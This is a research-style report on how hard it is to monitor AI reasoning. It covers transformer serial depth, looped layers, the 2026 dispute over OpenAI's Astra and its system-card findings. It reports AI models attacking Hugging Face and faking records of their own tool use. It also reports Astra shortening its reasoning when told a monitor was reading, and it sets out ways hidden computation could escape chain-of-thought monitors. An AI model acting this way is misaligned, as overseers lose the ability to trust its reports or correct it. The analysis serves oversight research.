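| Opaque memory that lasts between conversations | No limit in these terms |

A 100-layer transformer of the kind described earlier has a depth of about 8,600. If it had 1,000 latent thoughts in a row, the depth would be about 8.6 million. Writing 1,000 tokens involves just as much serial computation, but people can inspect it at 1,000 points.

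Wang and colleagues say that feeding back activations in the full-bandwidth transformer doesn't increase the order of the total serial depth while the model writes. That is correct, because an ordinary transformer can already do long calculations by writing tokens. But the opaque depth rises enormously, because a calculation can now run from one step to the next through the activations without being put into words.

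Some changes reduce the measured depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they calculated its depth for texts of just 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using experts.

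Redwood Research's version differs mainly in its fixed rule for which points count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues accept text that descends from human-understandable material, even if reinforcement learning has garbled it. Adding invented tokens to the vocabulary breaks the rule, even though the channel stays narrow. Sheffield and colleagues also define the allowed computation more precisely. Each operation takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and the whole circuit can have at most 10²⁶ operations.

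Under this rule, a model that writes itself notes or exchanges text with other models gains no depth, however long it works. But a group of models that exchanged activations would gain depth with every message in the chain. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once.

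Sheffield and colleagues think the measure overstates the risk from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose high score comes from a long series of very small calculations. They consider the increase in Kimi-K3, another open model, a real but limited concern.

### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, that OpenAI had used looped layers in Astra, a model it was about to release. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if the report was accurate.

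Looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

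Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can't do very long calculations in one pass, so it still has to write down long reasoning. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers, as looped models do, doesn't suppress a written chain of thought. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger ordinary model.

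Greenblatt replied that a company might be able to train a model to use many loops, release it with few, and increase the number when competitors caught up. Greenblatt asked whether Astra could run at much greater depth with little or no extra training, whether it was unusually good at reasoning without text, and whether the design would make future increases in depth more attractive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried about the precedent because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

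Published models offer some reassurance that the number of loops may stay small. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four. The research model Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and ran with up to 64 afterwards, but it had only 3.5 billion parameters. Ouro, a later model, used four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, used two. If a few loops remain the most efficient choice, competition won't necessarily push companies toward hundreds.

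Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, disagreed that any limit on depth would be enough. Experts on circuits had told him that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. A model may also need less hidden reasoning to deceive than people assumed. The models in the Hugging Face incident faked records of their own tool use. The essay on Astra's architecture suggests that a model could do this to gain more unmonitored thinking time, without planning a whole deception in one pass.

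Pachocki's reassurance also has a technical gap. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, describes a looped model that saves memory by reusing space in its cache. Suppose it makes ten passes per token but has room to store the results of only five. The sixth pass overwrites the first, so the next token's first pass can read the result of the previous token's sixth. Information can then move from later passes to earlier ones without going through a word. Each token still gets only ten passes, but the hidden calculation can grow with the length of the text.

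Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra works like this, and one commenter says such a design would be very hard to reconcile with the company's statements. Pachocki's figure doesn't settle the question, because it could be the depth for one token or for a whole text.

### What OpenAI disclosed after the release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest change is in what Astra can do without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of competition maths problem that each model could solve half the time in this way. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

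MBaert's test of long arithmetic points to the same conclusion. Without written reasoning, Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol, and about three times as many after MBaert removed some possible statistical shortcuts.

Extra depth could explain a gain this large. The essay on Astra's architecture cites an estimate, which it treats as uncertain, that having 1.3 times as many layers lets a model solve problems twice as long without writing out its reasoning. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is a little over three doublings, which at that rate would take about 2.3 times as many layers. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models is possible. But loops probably add less than new layers do, and better pretraining could produce the same gain.

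Astra can also control its own written reasoning better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking can. When asked to follow an arbitrary rule in that text, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says it is quite confident that its architecture didn't cause this change. It found that this control rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought, but it doesn't offer the same assurance about what caused that ability to rise.

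Much of the loss in monitoring comes from reasoning that is short or missing. Astra wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought more often than Sol did, and in one test it wrote less when told that a monitor was reading. The text it does write is also more compressed than Sol's. The AI Security Institute could generally understand it, but found more phrases with no clear meaning.

The bounded-depth argument has held up so far on long problems. OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly while working on software. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so they needed written reasoning. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide such reasoning in text about something else.

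Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gave three reasons: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. None of these requires a wider channel, so even if a company kept feeding back one token at a time, less and less of the model's thinking might pass through those tokens.

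OpenAI has still not published Astra's architecture. In a paper that takes the September disclosures into account, Sheffield and colleagues treat the looping as reported but unconfirmed, and consider it unclear why Astra is harder to monitor.
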